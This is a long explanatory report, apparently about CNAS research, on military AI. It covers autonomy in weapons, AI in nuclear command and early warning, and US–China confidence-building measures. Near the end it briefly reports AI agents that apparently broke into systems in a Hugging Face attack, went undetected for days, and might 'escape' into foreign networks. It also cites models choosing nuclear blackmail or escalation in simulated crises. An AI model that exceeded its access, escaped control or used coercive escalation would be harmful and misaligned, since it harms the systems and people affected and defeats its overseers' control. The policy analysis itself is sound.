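In April the military also revised its targeting doctrine without announcing it. The new text describes future AI that "initiates actions with human monitoring" and says that the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously. That statement about current practice is compatible with the doctrine, which describes the future.

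In June, President Trump signed a national security memorandum that ordered an updated directive on autonomy in weapons within 90 days, according to NewKerala's *Trump signs major AI directive for national security framework* (2026). That deadline passed in early September, and as of early December the Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a new version of the directive, numbered 3000.09. The memorandum also ordered the Pentagon to make it easier to buy advanced models from several companies (Rocco, *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*), which would make the department less dependent on any one supplier's terms.

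Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programs together. A 30 November memo set 1 October 2027 as the date for initial operations (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). A Senate bill would create a similar command with its own authority to run operational tests (National Law Review, *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*). That authority could speed up testing, but a command meant to field drones quickly would judge whether its own drones are ready, while DOT&E has fewer people to check.

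### How much does slow testing cost?

If a base has no working defense against drones, every extra month of testing leaves its soldiers exposed to attacks that could kill them. In a 28 September memo on counter-drone systems, Hegseth tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Officials can give interim approval when testing shows low or manageable risk. The services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk.

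Most of that is sensible, since a second review of an unchanged jammer reveals little. With AI, it depends on what counts as a material change. Retraining the software or moving it from a desert to a forest should count, because either can make the old results misleading.

Scharre also wants the Pentagon to adopt AI faster, but he called it a "fallacy" that policies or worries about ethics are what hold it back. He blamed bureaucracy, slow purchasing and military culture. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Steckler, 2026), does list testing requirements among eight bottlenecks. But cutting the testers leaves the remaining staff with just as much to test, so they have to take longer or check less.

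Rushing a weapon into service can also gain the military nothing, because commanders will switch off a weapon they can't trust. After the second Patriot shootdown in 2003, the military effectively took the system offline for the rest of the invasion. Scharre called the loss of trust in the system even more catastrophic than the shootdowns.

### Should the law go further?

Some critics think better testing isn't enough. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revised directive an "inadequate response" to the ethical, legal, accountability and security problems of autonomous weapons, and campaigns for a binding treaty. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* adds that the directive doesn't cover the CIA, border control or the police. Scharre doesn't think autonomy is inherently illegal or unethical. Test results can't settle this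 disagreement, which is partly about values, because the ethical objection would apply even to a weapon that never hit the wrong target.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes an in-between option, a law requiring a minimum of human involvement in decisions to kill. It argues that autonomy is most useful when communications fail, which is also when AI is most fragile and no human can step in. Wallin's two drones are in that situation. A law would also be harder to change than a directive, which the president can order the Pentagon to rewrite in 90 days.

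How much such a law would weaken the military depends on what it counts as human involvement. If a person had to approve every strike, drones that lost their radio link could not attack, so an enemy could stop their attacks with a jammer. If a commander could approve strikes in advance, for a small area and a short time, the drones could still attack without the link. But the commander would need to know how they behave in that terrain and weather, which requires testing.

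## Where may AI enter nuclear command and early warning?

Systems that warn of a nuclear attack are the hardest to test, because no country has ever suffered a nuclear missile strike that engineers could use as an example. CNAS authors have written about this problem since 2019. They would allow some AI in nuclear operations because they expect it to help with certain tasks, but they think it could be disastrous in others.

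These tasks belong to nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people, sensors, links and procedures a state uses to detect an attack and to order or withhold the use of nuclear weapons. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, according to the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*. NC3 work has roughly five stages.

| Stage | What happens | Possible uses of AI | Danger |
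|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Satellites and radars look for launches | Picking out missiles in a mass of data | Moderate, if a second kind of sensor can confirm the result |
| Assessment | Officers judge whether the signals mean an attack | Combining intelligence and estimating an enemy's intentions | High, because there is little time to check |
| Decision | A leader chooses whether to use nuclear weapons | Recommending a response, or launching without one | Extreme |
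| Transmission | Orders reach the forces | Blocking hackers and routing messages around damaged links | Fairly low, unless the system can issue orders itself |
| Delivery | Missiles, aircraft or submarines carry out the order | Guiding a missile; flying a bomber without a crew | Low for guidance, high for armed drones on patrol |

The danger depends largely on whether anyone has time to check the AI's output. The Federation of American Scientists (2025) reported on a workshop whose presenters worried most about outputs that people can't validate but that are meant to support rapid decisions. They saw little risk in using AI for logistics or for predicting equipment maintenance needs. The attendees knew of no process or metrics for judging proposals to add more AI to nuclear command, control and communications.

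### Why would a frightened state automate more?

Nuclear forces must always be ready to launch on command and must never launch by accident. No organization can fully guarantee both. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) argued in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that a state's willingness to take risks with automation depends on its confidence that it could retaliate after a first strike.

Suppose that a leader receives a warning and must decide whether to launch before the missiles land. Let F be the harm from launching on a false alarm, and N the extra harm from waiting if the attack is real. Launching does less expected harm only if the probability of a real attack is greater than

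F / (F + N)

A country whose submarines would survive a first strike can retaliate later, so it loses little by waiting. With invented values of 100 for F and 5 for N, it should not launch unless it is more than 95 percent sure that an attack is real. If a first strike would destroy a country's whole arsenal, N might be 100, and the threshold would drop to 50 percent. Such a country also has a stronger reason to buy machines that detect attacks sooner, or that can retaliate if its leaders are dead.

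According to Horowitz and colleagues, American officials worried mainly about a false positive, in which an early-warning system reports an attack that isn't happening. Chinese officials worried more about a false negative, in which the system misses a real attack, because they feared a surprise strike that could disarm them. China was investing in AI to support its commanders' decisions partly for this reason.

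The Soviet Union reportedly went much further with Perimeter, often called a "dead hand". Officers would activate it in a crisis, and its light, radiation, seismic and pressure sensors would look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If the system detected one and could not reach the General Staff, it would wait about 15 minutes to an hour, then pass launch authority to duty officers in a bunker. They could send up rockets that broadcast launch codes to the missile silos.

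Former Soviet officers said Perimeter was meant to calm their own leaders rather than deter the Americans. Leaders who knew that retaliation was certain could wait out an ambiguous warning. The Soviets kept the system secret from the Americans, and it could not deter them unless they knew about it.

The theory fits Perimeter well, but the only evidence for it is a few cases and the recollections of retired officers. Some of these officers said the Soviet Union never put the system into service. Senior Russian officials later described it as "combat ready" in 2011 and "improved" in 2018.

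### Why would most alarms be false?

A warning system can be extremely accurate and still be wrong nearly every time it sounds the alarm. Suppose that a real surprise attack happens once in 1,000 years, that the system detects 99 percent of attacks, and that it gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000, or about once every 27 years. In 1,000 years it would produce about 36 false alarms and one real one. If p is the chance of an attack on a given day, d the detection rate and f the daily rate of false alarms, the probability that an alarm is real is

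pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

which here is just under 3 percent. If AI cut the false alarms to a tenth, the figure would rise to only 21 percent, so about four alarms in five would still be false.

The answer also depends on how likely an attack seemed before the alarm. With the original system, the results are as follows.

| Chance of an attack that day | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|
| 1 in 365,000 (once in 1,000 years) | 3 percent |
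| 1 in 10,000 | 50 percent |
| 1 in 100 | 99 percent |

When Stanislav Petrov faced a false alarm in 1983, a siren sounded, a red screen flashed "launch", and the computer gave the report its highest level of confidence. Petrov later said he had put the odds of a real attack at 50/50, which happens to match the middle row. He had doubts because the report showed only a small number of missiles and Soviet ground radars had not detected them.

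A more frightened officer could have started from the bottom row and trusted the same alarm completely. A KGB computer program called VRYAN may have encouraged such fear among Soviet leaders. The KGB built it to compare American and Soviet strength and tell leaders when they would need to strike first. Intelligence officers tended to feed it reports that matched their leaders' suspicions, so its assessments reinforced those suspicions. Later in 1983, Soviet leaders allegedly put some forces on higher readiness when they feared that a NATO exercise called Able Archer was cover for an attack.

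An AI tool for assessment could make a false alarm more dangerous even if the sensors didn't change. If the tool had already raised a leader's estimate of the chance of an attack from one in 10,000 to one in 100, an alarm that would otherwise have suggested a 50 percent chance of an attack would make one seem almost certain.

The United States guards against false alarms by requiring two independent kinds of sensor, such as satellites and ground radars, to confirm a possible attack. If each gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000 and their faults are unrelated, a double alarm is more than 99 percent likely to be real, even if attacks are expected only once in 1,000 years. If one false alarm in 100 affects both sensors, that probability drops to 73 percent. If one in ten does, it drops to 21 percent, and the second sensor helps no more than the improved AI did.

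### Is a human in the loop enough?

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (War on the Rocks, January 2024), Michael Depp and Paul Scharre argued that keeping a human in the loop was a good principle but that it left most practical questions open. The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review had promised to keep a human in the loop for every action critical to informing or carrying out the president's nuclear decisions. Depp and Scharre asked which actions those were. An officer who reads an algorithm's recommendation to the president is in the loop but may not know whether the recommendation is sound.

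Perimeter would also pass a simple version of the test. According to former officers, a person still makes the final decision to launch, although that person is a fairly junior officer in a bunker who has strong reason to think Moscow has been destroyed.

People are also bad at watching a machine for hours and then suddenly taking over, even if they aren't especially prone to automation bias. Depp and Scharre therefore wanted the Pentagon to issue guidance on several points:

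- whether the human only steps in when AI fails, or takes part in analyzing the data and developing options
- how much of the raw data the human must see
- how the system words its findings
- whether two independent AI systems, with different algorithms and training data, must agree

The wording of an algorithm's report could matter a lot. An algorithm that detects a missile being fueled could report "fueling" or "preparing to launch". "Fueling" describes what it detected and might lead an analyst to look for more information, while "preparing to launch" is a conclusion that may be wrong. The Soviet early-warning system made this mistake in 1983, when it detected a flash and reported a launch.

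Using two algorithms is sensible, but making them independent would be difficult. Developers would have to train both on simulations because there are no real attacks to learn from. Two teams with the same idea of how a war begins could then build systems with the same blind spot.

Depp and Scharre took firmer positions on two other issues. They wanted the United States to renounce dead hand systems explicitly, although its policy already seemed to rule them out. Some American analysts disagree. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) quotes Lowther and McGiffin, who wrote in 2019 that the United States might need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence". Depp and Scharre thought it safer to answer the same threat by making American forces better able to survive a first strike. More survivable forces lower N in the formula, so a leader has less reason to act on a doubtful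 alarm.

They also wanted a ban on nuclear weapons aboard drones that can return to base. Launching a ballistic missile means deciding to attack, but a nuclear-armed drone could go out on patrol before anyone had decided to attack, and its operators might then lose contact with it. In 2017 a small Army drone flew more than 600 miles from Arizona to Denver after its operators lost communications. Russia is developing Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear-armed underwater vehicle that could in principle go on patrol before a decision to attack.

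The Pentagon can change its own policy, so Depp and Scharre saw advantages in a law. A bipartisan House bill of April 2023 would have barred funding for any system that launches nuclear weapons without "meaningful human control". But Depp and Scharre didn't answer most of the questions they raised about the human's role. If a law didn't define "meaningful", the Pentagon or the courts would have to answer them.

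### What changes with three nuclear powers?

The Center for a New American Security's *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025), by Jacob Stokes, Colin Kahl, Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Nicholas Lokker, covers more than launch decisions. China is building up its arsenal, so a nuclear order that the United States and Russia once dominated now has three leading powers, and three rivalries to keep stable instead of one. A missile defense that the United States builds against China, for example, may also alarm Russia.

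Stokes and his co-authors identified three areas in which AI could create nuclear risks. The first is nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). The second is the nuclear balance itself, for instance if AI helps one side find the other's weapons. The third is entanglement, in which a conventional conflict spills over into nuclear forces. For example, an AI cyber tool might attack a satellite because it carries messages for an enemy's army. If the satellite also warns of nuclear attacks, the enemy may think a first strike has begun.

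Researchers at the Center for a New American Security thought the danger of any particular use depended on the role of humans, on whether the AI became a single point of failure, and on whether it favored attackers or defenders. These factors can conflict. An AI system that protects a warning network from hackers favors the defender, but if every part of the network relies on it, one flaw could disable the whole network.

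Their eight recommendations include:

- learning how all three countries use AI in nuclear operations, and covering AI in reviews of the US arsenal
- developing policy and technical criteria for how and when to keep humans in the loop
- promoting norms for safe use, and discussing AI in talks on nuclear risk
- investing in AI for cyber and space defense, so that rivals have less reason to attack there
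- consulting allies that rely on American nuclear protection
- seeking ways to manage crises with China and Russia

The recommendation on criteria is closest to what Depp and Scharre had asked for a year earlier. It covers all nuclear-related processes, so it would apply to a warning algorithm as well as a launch order.

### AI that finds submarines

A country could keep AI out of its own command system and still frighten a rival into automating, by using AI to track the rival's nuclear forces. Horowitz and colleagues noted that nuclear retaliation depends on submarines and mobile missiles that an enemy can't track long enough to destroy. Machine learning could search sensor data for them, and uncrewed vessels could follow submarines.

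The attacker would have to be almost perfect. Suppose a country has 50 mobile missiles, and its enemy has a 90 percent chance of finding and destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all 50 is

0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005

or about one in 200, and on average five would survive. With a 99 percent chance for each missile, the figure rises to about 60 percent. The last few points of accuracy make an enormous difference, but they are also the hardest to gain, since the attacker needs the location of every launcher at the same moment.

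A nuclear-armed country can't be sure how good its enemy's AI is, and may prepare for the worst. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* includes this problem in its theory, in which countries' beliefs about technological progress affect the risks they will take with nuclear AI. A false belief that submarines can no longer hide in the oceans could be enough to make a government ready its missiles for faster launch.

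*By 2040, artificial intelligence could upend nuclear stability* (2018), an article about a RAND paper, reported much the same worry. RAND thought AI-controlled doomsday machines were unlikely but feared that AI would encourage humans to take apocalyptic risks. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* still takes this view, arguing that governments are unlikely ever to delegate a launch to machines, but that AI makes war more likely by encouraging arms races and miscalculation and by speeding up conflict.

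### Could AI give leaders more time?

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) found in a search of work published since 2022 that most of the literature on the subject is negative. But there is a serious case for using AI in early warning, and the CNAS-linked authors accept much of it.

AI could sort sensor data faster than people and recognize some false alarms. If it cut the time needed to assess a warning from six minutes to two, a president would have four more minutes to think. It could also monitor a rival's forces continuously, which could help reassure leaders when nothing unusual was happening. Networks that repair themselves, or long-endurance drones that relay messages when satellites fail, would make it harder to cut leaders off from their forces, so leaders would have less reason to launch early.

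The case for better communications seems the strongest, because engineers can test a network by jamming it themselves but have no comparable test for a prediction of nuclear attack. Horowitz and colleagues doubted that a system could learn the signs of a surprise strike without examples, and thought machine learning could at best report that something was abnormal. A country that fears an attack and prepares to retaliate can look much like one preparing to attack. Leaders would also learn little about how the system would perform in a crisis from years of accurate reports in peacetime, though they might well trust it more.

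Faster assessment may not give the president more time either. A military that can assess a warning in two minutes might wait longer for better data, but it might also adopt a plan that requires a faster response. Perimeter was supposed to give Soviet leaders more time, but the way it did this made an accidental launch easier.

The case for using AI to recommend a response is much weaker. According to Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI*, researchers at King's College London found that advanced models resorted to nuclear blackmail or escalation in 95 percent of simulated crises. A simulation can't show what a model would advise in a real crisis, but the result is a good reason not to use models for this purpose.

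### What have the three powers promised?

On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security advisor, said it was the first time the two countries had made this statement. Dawn reported that China's official summary also included this point.

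| Country | Public position | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A human in the loop for actions critical to the president's nuclear decisions (2022); a joint statement on human control with Britain and France (2022); the statement with China (2024) | Which actions are critical, and what the human must do |
| China | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons (2024) | Whether this limits AI in warning, assessment or advice |
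| Russia | Nuclear war must never be fought; dialogue on nuclear risks (2026) | Whether Russia accepts human control as a rule, and what happens to Perimeter and Poseidon |

The 2024 statement is useful because it publicly rules out handing the launch decision to a machine. But it covers only one of the five stages, so China or the United States could let AI assess a warning and recommend a response without breaking it. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2025) adds that states haven't agreed on what terms such as "human control" and "human in the loop" mean.

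In a June interview, *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), Scharre and Depp called the statement a valuable first step and described progress since 2024 as modest. They also said nuclear AI was a lower priority at the Pentagon, which was more interested in using AI for planning, intelligence and office work. Some nuclear projects were continuing, including AI for NC3 cybersecurity.

A broader agreement seemed possible in November 2026. Nakanune.ru's *Китай, Россия и США готовят договоренность о контроле ИИ в ядерной сфере* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, reported that American, Chinese and Russian diplomats were discussing a common position on AI in nuclear command. But when Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November, their declaration didn't mention AI. The full text in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) reaffirms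 that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promises a dialogue on nuclear risks.

They set no timetable for it, and Putin said nobody would have to comply with the declaration, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Trump said he and Xi had agreed that AI guardrails were good, which is much vaguer than the 2024 statement.

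The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* calls for a binding agreement on human control, automated "firebreaks" that stop AI from escalating toward nuclear use, independent audits and regular reports by militaries. Audits would be the hardest to get, because a country would have to let outsiders examine some of its most secret software. Prospects for nuclear treaties are also poor, since New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) nonetheless suggests that rivals may find it easier to agree on AI in nuclear operations than on other nuclear or AI issues.

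They could also reduce false alarms without mentioning AI, by telling each other before they test missiles. Russia already has agreements to do this with the United States and China, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility*. China has rejected calls for new agreements, but it voluntarily notified the United States before its missile tests in the Pacific in 2024 and 2026.

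## What agreements could stop an AI incident from starting a war?

Confidence-building measures make war by mistake less likely. States can tell rivals about missile tests in advance, let in observers, agree on rules of conduct, or keep forces at lower readiness. Under arms control, states instead give up certain weapons or ways of using them. The United States and the Soviet Union turned to confidence-building after the Cuban Missile Crisis because each wanted any war between them to at least be deliberate. In June 1963, they agreed to set up a hotline.

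Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre applied the idea to military AI in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021). Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney had already made an academic case for it in *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). The CNAS report presents about a dozen measures for further study without formally advocating any of them.

### How could an accident turn into a clash?

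Rival forces already meet regularly in places such as the South China Sea and the India–China border. Their leaders rely on people to follow guidance like "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war." An officer knows roughly what that means when a foreign ship does something odd. Horowitz and Scharre pointed out that an autonomous ship follows its program, even in a situation its designers never imagined. Language models have become much better at interpreting broad instructions since 2021, but that improvement is a weak reason to let one control a missile launcher.

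Two autonomous systems can also react to each other faster than anyone can intervene. Each might work as designed and still respond to the other in a way that neither side's engineers predicted. If jamming has cut the radio link, commanders can't recall their system, even after political leaders have agreed to a cease-fire. Similarly, in the War of 1812, armies fought the Battle of New Orleans after negotiators had signed a peace treaty, because the news hadn't reached them.

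If a drone fires on a ship, for example, the ship's government has to guess whether the drone's government ordered the attack, or whether the drone malfunctioned or followed a badly written rule.

Even a drone under human control can cause a crisis. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz, and the two governments disagreed about whether it had entered Iranian airspace. President Trump approved retaliatory strikes and then called them off. People were operating that drone remotely, so Washington at least knew what commands they had sent it.

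### The proposed measures

Apart from limits on nuclear uses, Horowitz and Scharre discussed these options.

| Measure | How it could help | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Public principles for military AI | Show rivals, and a country's own officials, what responsible use means | They ring hollow if the country ignores them |
| Talks between academics ("Track II") | Let experts explore ideas at little risk | They commit no government to anything |
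| Talks between militaries | Let one side ask how the other's new drone will behave | They are hardest to hold when trust is lowest |
| A code of conduct | Puts shared principles in writing | Negotiators may get stuck on details |
| Openness about testing, and common test standards | Reduce the pressure to field untested systems | A rival's weapons may improve |
| Joint civilian research on AI safety | Builds habits of cooperation | The results may have military uses |
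| Markings on autonomous systems | Show other forces how autonomous a machine is | Others may misread or distrust the signal |
| Areas closed to autonomous systems | Keep them away from airliners or disputed borders | A government may seem to be giving up a territorial claim |
| An autonomous incidents agreement | Sets rules for encounters and a way to discuss them | States will break rules that put them at a disadvantage |

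Sharing test methods could help a rival build more effective weapons. Better testing might let China fix a drone that sometimes mistakes fishing boats for warships, which would make everyone safer in peacetime but give China a better weapon in a war. Horowitz and Scharre didn't say whether the faulty drone or the improved one is the greater danger. They suggested that a government could limit the problem by describing its testing process without sharing technical details. The United States already does something similar with legal reviews of weapons. It encourages other countries to conduct them but keeps its own private.

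Markings could be paint, lights or a radio broadcast. They would have to be very simple, because a foreign captain would know much less about a machine than its own operators, and even they can misunderstand what mode it is in, as a Patriot crew apparently did in 2003.

### What made the Incidents at Sea Agreement work?

The incidents agreement is the most developed proposal, and it is modeled on one from the Cold War. American and Soviet warships used to follow each other closely, cut across each other's paths and practice attacks. In May 1972 the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which prohibited most of this. Ships had to keep clear of each other's formations and use recognized signals when maneuvering nearby. They could not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at each other, or shine searchlights at each other's bridges. The navies also had to give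 notice of dangerous exercises, report collisions through their naval attachés, and meet every year to review how the agreement was working.

The agreement didn't limit the number of ships or where they could go, so neither navy had to give up anything important. Captains could see violations from the bridge, so no inspectors were needed. Naval officers, who had a personal interest in avoiding collisions, handled complaints privately. Horowitz and Scharre wrote only of the agreement's "perceived success", a sensible caution because relations between the two countries were also improving in 1972. The agreement didn't prevent deliberate confrontations. In February 1988, Soviet ships bumped two American warships that had entered Black Sea waters claimed by the Soviet Union.

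Much of this needs rewriting for vessels with no captain aboard. A person can judge whether a ship is "well clear" of another, but a program needs a specific distance. A drone has to recognize foreign signals and send its own. Its owner also has to decide what it will do when it loses contact, and keep records that can replace a captain's report.

Horowitz and Scharre found another useful precedent in maritime prize law, which developed in Europe from the 12th century. Warships and privateers spent long periods out of contact with their governments, so prize law set rules for which ships they could attack, how they had to identify themselves, and how they had to treat a captured crew. Autonomous systems would similarly operate out of contact, under rules set before they left.

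### One encounter with and without an agreement

Suppose country A sends an armed, uncrewed patrol ship into waters that country B also claims. The drone is programmed to follow foreign warships at 500 meters and to fire only if fired upon. Jamming has cut its link to headquarters. At night a frigate from B turns sharply to shake it off, and the drone turns too. The frigate's captain sees a boat heading straight at his ship, gets no answer on the radio and fires warning shots. The drone classifies them as an attack and fires back, killing two sailors. A's commanders first hear about this from B's government, which is calling it an act of war. They can't say that the drone malfunctioned, because it followed its program.

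The CNAS report suggests that an agreement could include rules of behavior, information about deployments in disputed areas, and a hotline. Under such an agreement, A might have told B's navy that drones were operating there. The drone might have to broadcast that it has no crew, stay two kilometers from crewed warships, and leave the area if it lost its link. The frigate would have no reason to turn sharply. If a fault brought the drone closer anyway, the captain could call A's duty officer, learn that A had lost contact with it, and get permission to disable it. A would lose an expensive drone, but nobody would die.

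The hotline matters more than it might seem, because a distance rule makes any violation look more suspicious. Suppose that during a crisis one drone in 100 has orders to attack, and that 90 percent of attacking drones come close. Without the rule, 10 percent of harmless drones come close too. The chance that an approaching drone is attacking is then

(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1) ≈ 0.08

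If the rule cuts harmless approaches to 0.5 percent, the probability that an approaching drone is hostile rises to about 0.65. Close approaches become much rarer, but the captain has a better reason to shoot when one happens, and about a third of the drones he shot would be harmless. He could avoid shooting some of those by making a phone call first, if he has time.

A country could also act alone by announcing that its drones never shoot first but will shoot back. If every country did so, none of the drones should ever start a fight. But this assumes that they can tell when someone has shot at them. Suppose that two drones meet and each has a one in 1,000 chance of wrongly deciding that it is under attack. Over 500 such encounters, the chance of at least one mistaken shot is

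1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

and the other drone would then shoot back for a perfectly good reason.

### What did the 2023 declaration add?

The United States announced the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in The Hague in February 2023. By late 2024, more than 50 countries had endorsed it, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, but China and Russia had not.

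Governments that endorse it say they will test military AI throughout its life, train the people who use it and have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses. They also promise to make it possible to detect unintended behavior and switch systems off. The document includes several items from the 2021 list, mainly the public principles and the emphasis on testing.

The declaration isn't legally binding and doesn't provide for inspections. It also has no rules for encounters between ships or aircraft, so it wouldn't help the captain of the frigate decide what to do. It may still prevent some accidents by encouraging countries to field better drones. But most of its supporters are American allies or partners, and the most dangerous encounters are likely to involve China or Russia.

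### Have the United States and China agreed on anything?

Chinese and American officials held their countries' first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to 工商時報's *陸美首次AI對話5／14日內瓦舉行*, a Taiwanese newspaper report based on China's official account, they discussed AI's risks and how to govern it, and China complained about American restrictions. The listed participants came from foreign policy, science, commerce and internet agencies, and neither country's defense ministry was listed.

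The talks resumed in September 2026 alongside trade negotiations (China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026)). On 25 September, after Trump and Xi met in Washington, the White House announced a "communication channel" for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November (Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026)). InfoCom, a Greek technology site, pointed out that the announcement didn't specify when the channel would start, which incidents it would cover or what each side would have to share.

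Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the US side in the talks, suggested they might cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups (Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*). A Chinese commentary republished in 华尔街见闻's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* predicted that negotiators would begin with more basic questions, such as what counts as a major risk, how quickly a country must report an incident, and what happens if it doesn't.

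Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that one likely trigger would be an agent breaking into computers in either country. Both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents. The Hugging Face attack shows why, since OpenAI took nine days to discover that its agents were probably responsible. If they had broken into a Chinese hospital, Washington might not have known to call Beijing during those nine days, even with a working hotline.

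It isn't clear whether the November exchange took place, as no public account of it seems to have appeared by early December. Bessent said on 10 November that preparations had begun, and The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that the two sides would share testing methods and set up a direct alert channel. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from Taiwan's UDN, gave the date as 27 November. A Caixin commentary published on 24 November still listed the talks as due that month.

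On 20 November, Bessent announced a broader understanding on military AI, saying that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes (Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that the agreement didn't appear in any written statement. The Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for AI to remain under human control but doesn't mention military decisions.

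Both leaders may have meant what Bessent said, but Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* raises the question of whether a person could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm each attack. In the example above, country A could say that a human was involved because an officer had approved the drone's patrol.

A less publicized negotiation may matter more for incidents involving ships and drones. The two militaries are working on a memorandum on preventing accidents, but progress has been slow, partly because American officials disagree among themselves, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Military officials also met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communications, and in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to discuss unsafe encounters at sea. These talks involve the people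 who would handle a clash between a drone and a frigate, while the AI channel, as officials have described it so far, seems better suited to dealing with an escaped AI agent.

### Would China answer?

The United States and China reached maritime safety agreements in 1998 and 2014, but dangerous encounters have continued. They also have military hotlines, but China has often failed to answer American calls. After an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided in April 2001, US officials struggled to reach anyone in Beijing. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister refused to take a call from his American counterpart.

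This is a serious problem for any plan that relies on a quick conversation. In the example, the distance rule, the drone's broadcast and its instruction to leave when it lost contact would all still help if nobody answered the phone. An agreement with China should probably put as much as possible into the machines' programs and leave less to the hotline.

Compliance is also hard to verify. Satellites can count missile silos, but they can't show whether a drone's software allows it to shoot first, and an update could change that software overnight. An article in Lawfare warns that it is easier to lie about a technology that gives little outward evidence of its owner's plans. Horowitz and Scharre replied that other countries can see how a drone behaves even if they can't see its code. For example, a frigate's radar can show whether the drone stayed two kilometers away. This doesn't prove that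 the drone would behave the same way in a war, but an incidents agreement only has to prevent accidents in peacetime. Watching behavior is much less useful for checking promises about testing, such as those in the 2023 declaration, because a rival can't see the tests.

Detecting violations won't prevent them if a country gains too much by breaking the agreement. Before the First World War, prize law required a warship to stop a merchant ship and protect its crew before sinking it. A submarine that surfaced to do this could easily be sunk itself, so navies eventually ignored the rule. Agreements on the India–China border have worked better. They didn't prevent deadly fighting in 2020, but both armies mostly avoided using firearms, as they had agreed, and this probably saved lives.

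Horowitz and Scharre's main reply to skeptics was that two countries can make such an agreement without trusting or liking each other, as long as both want to avoid an accidental war. They thought similar efforts in cyberspace had failed partly because the major powers lacked a common interest. That is a bad sign for the new incident channel. An American agent that escapes into a Chinese network may look exactly like an American spying operation, and Beijing has little reason to believe Washington's claim that the escape was an accident. Danzig had wanted Washington to go further and help its opponents keep control of their own systems, which would require even more trust.

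The common interest is clearer at sea, though the United States and China don't share it equally. In 1972 the American and Soviet navies were harassing each other all over the world, so both benefited from stopping. China mostly meets American ships near its own coast, and Chinese officials have objected that safety rules make it easier for the US Navy to operate there. Some Chinese officers disagree. Zhou Bo, a senior colonel, wrote in February 2020 that the two countries should adopt confidence-building measures, including for military AI, and cited the 1972 agreement as an example. His view may become more popular in Beijing as China sends more drones far from home, where nervous foreign captains will have to interpret what they are doing.

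## How far has CNAS shaped US policy, and who pays for its work?

CNAS says it punches "well above its weight in policy impact" and has "launched experts into government". It is easy to confirm that its people get government jobs, but harder to show that its reports change what governments do.

A claim that CNAS influenced a policy is well supported when its proposal came first, matches the policy in detail and has a direct link to it. For example, an official document or a participant might credit the proposal, or its author might have helped write the policy. Resemblance alone is weak evidence because CNAS makes so many recommendations. Its reports on smuggling, AGI, weapons testing and nuclear risk contain 31 in total. If the government would have adopted a tenth of those anyway, CNAS could point to about three successes without having influenced anyone.

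### Under Biden

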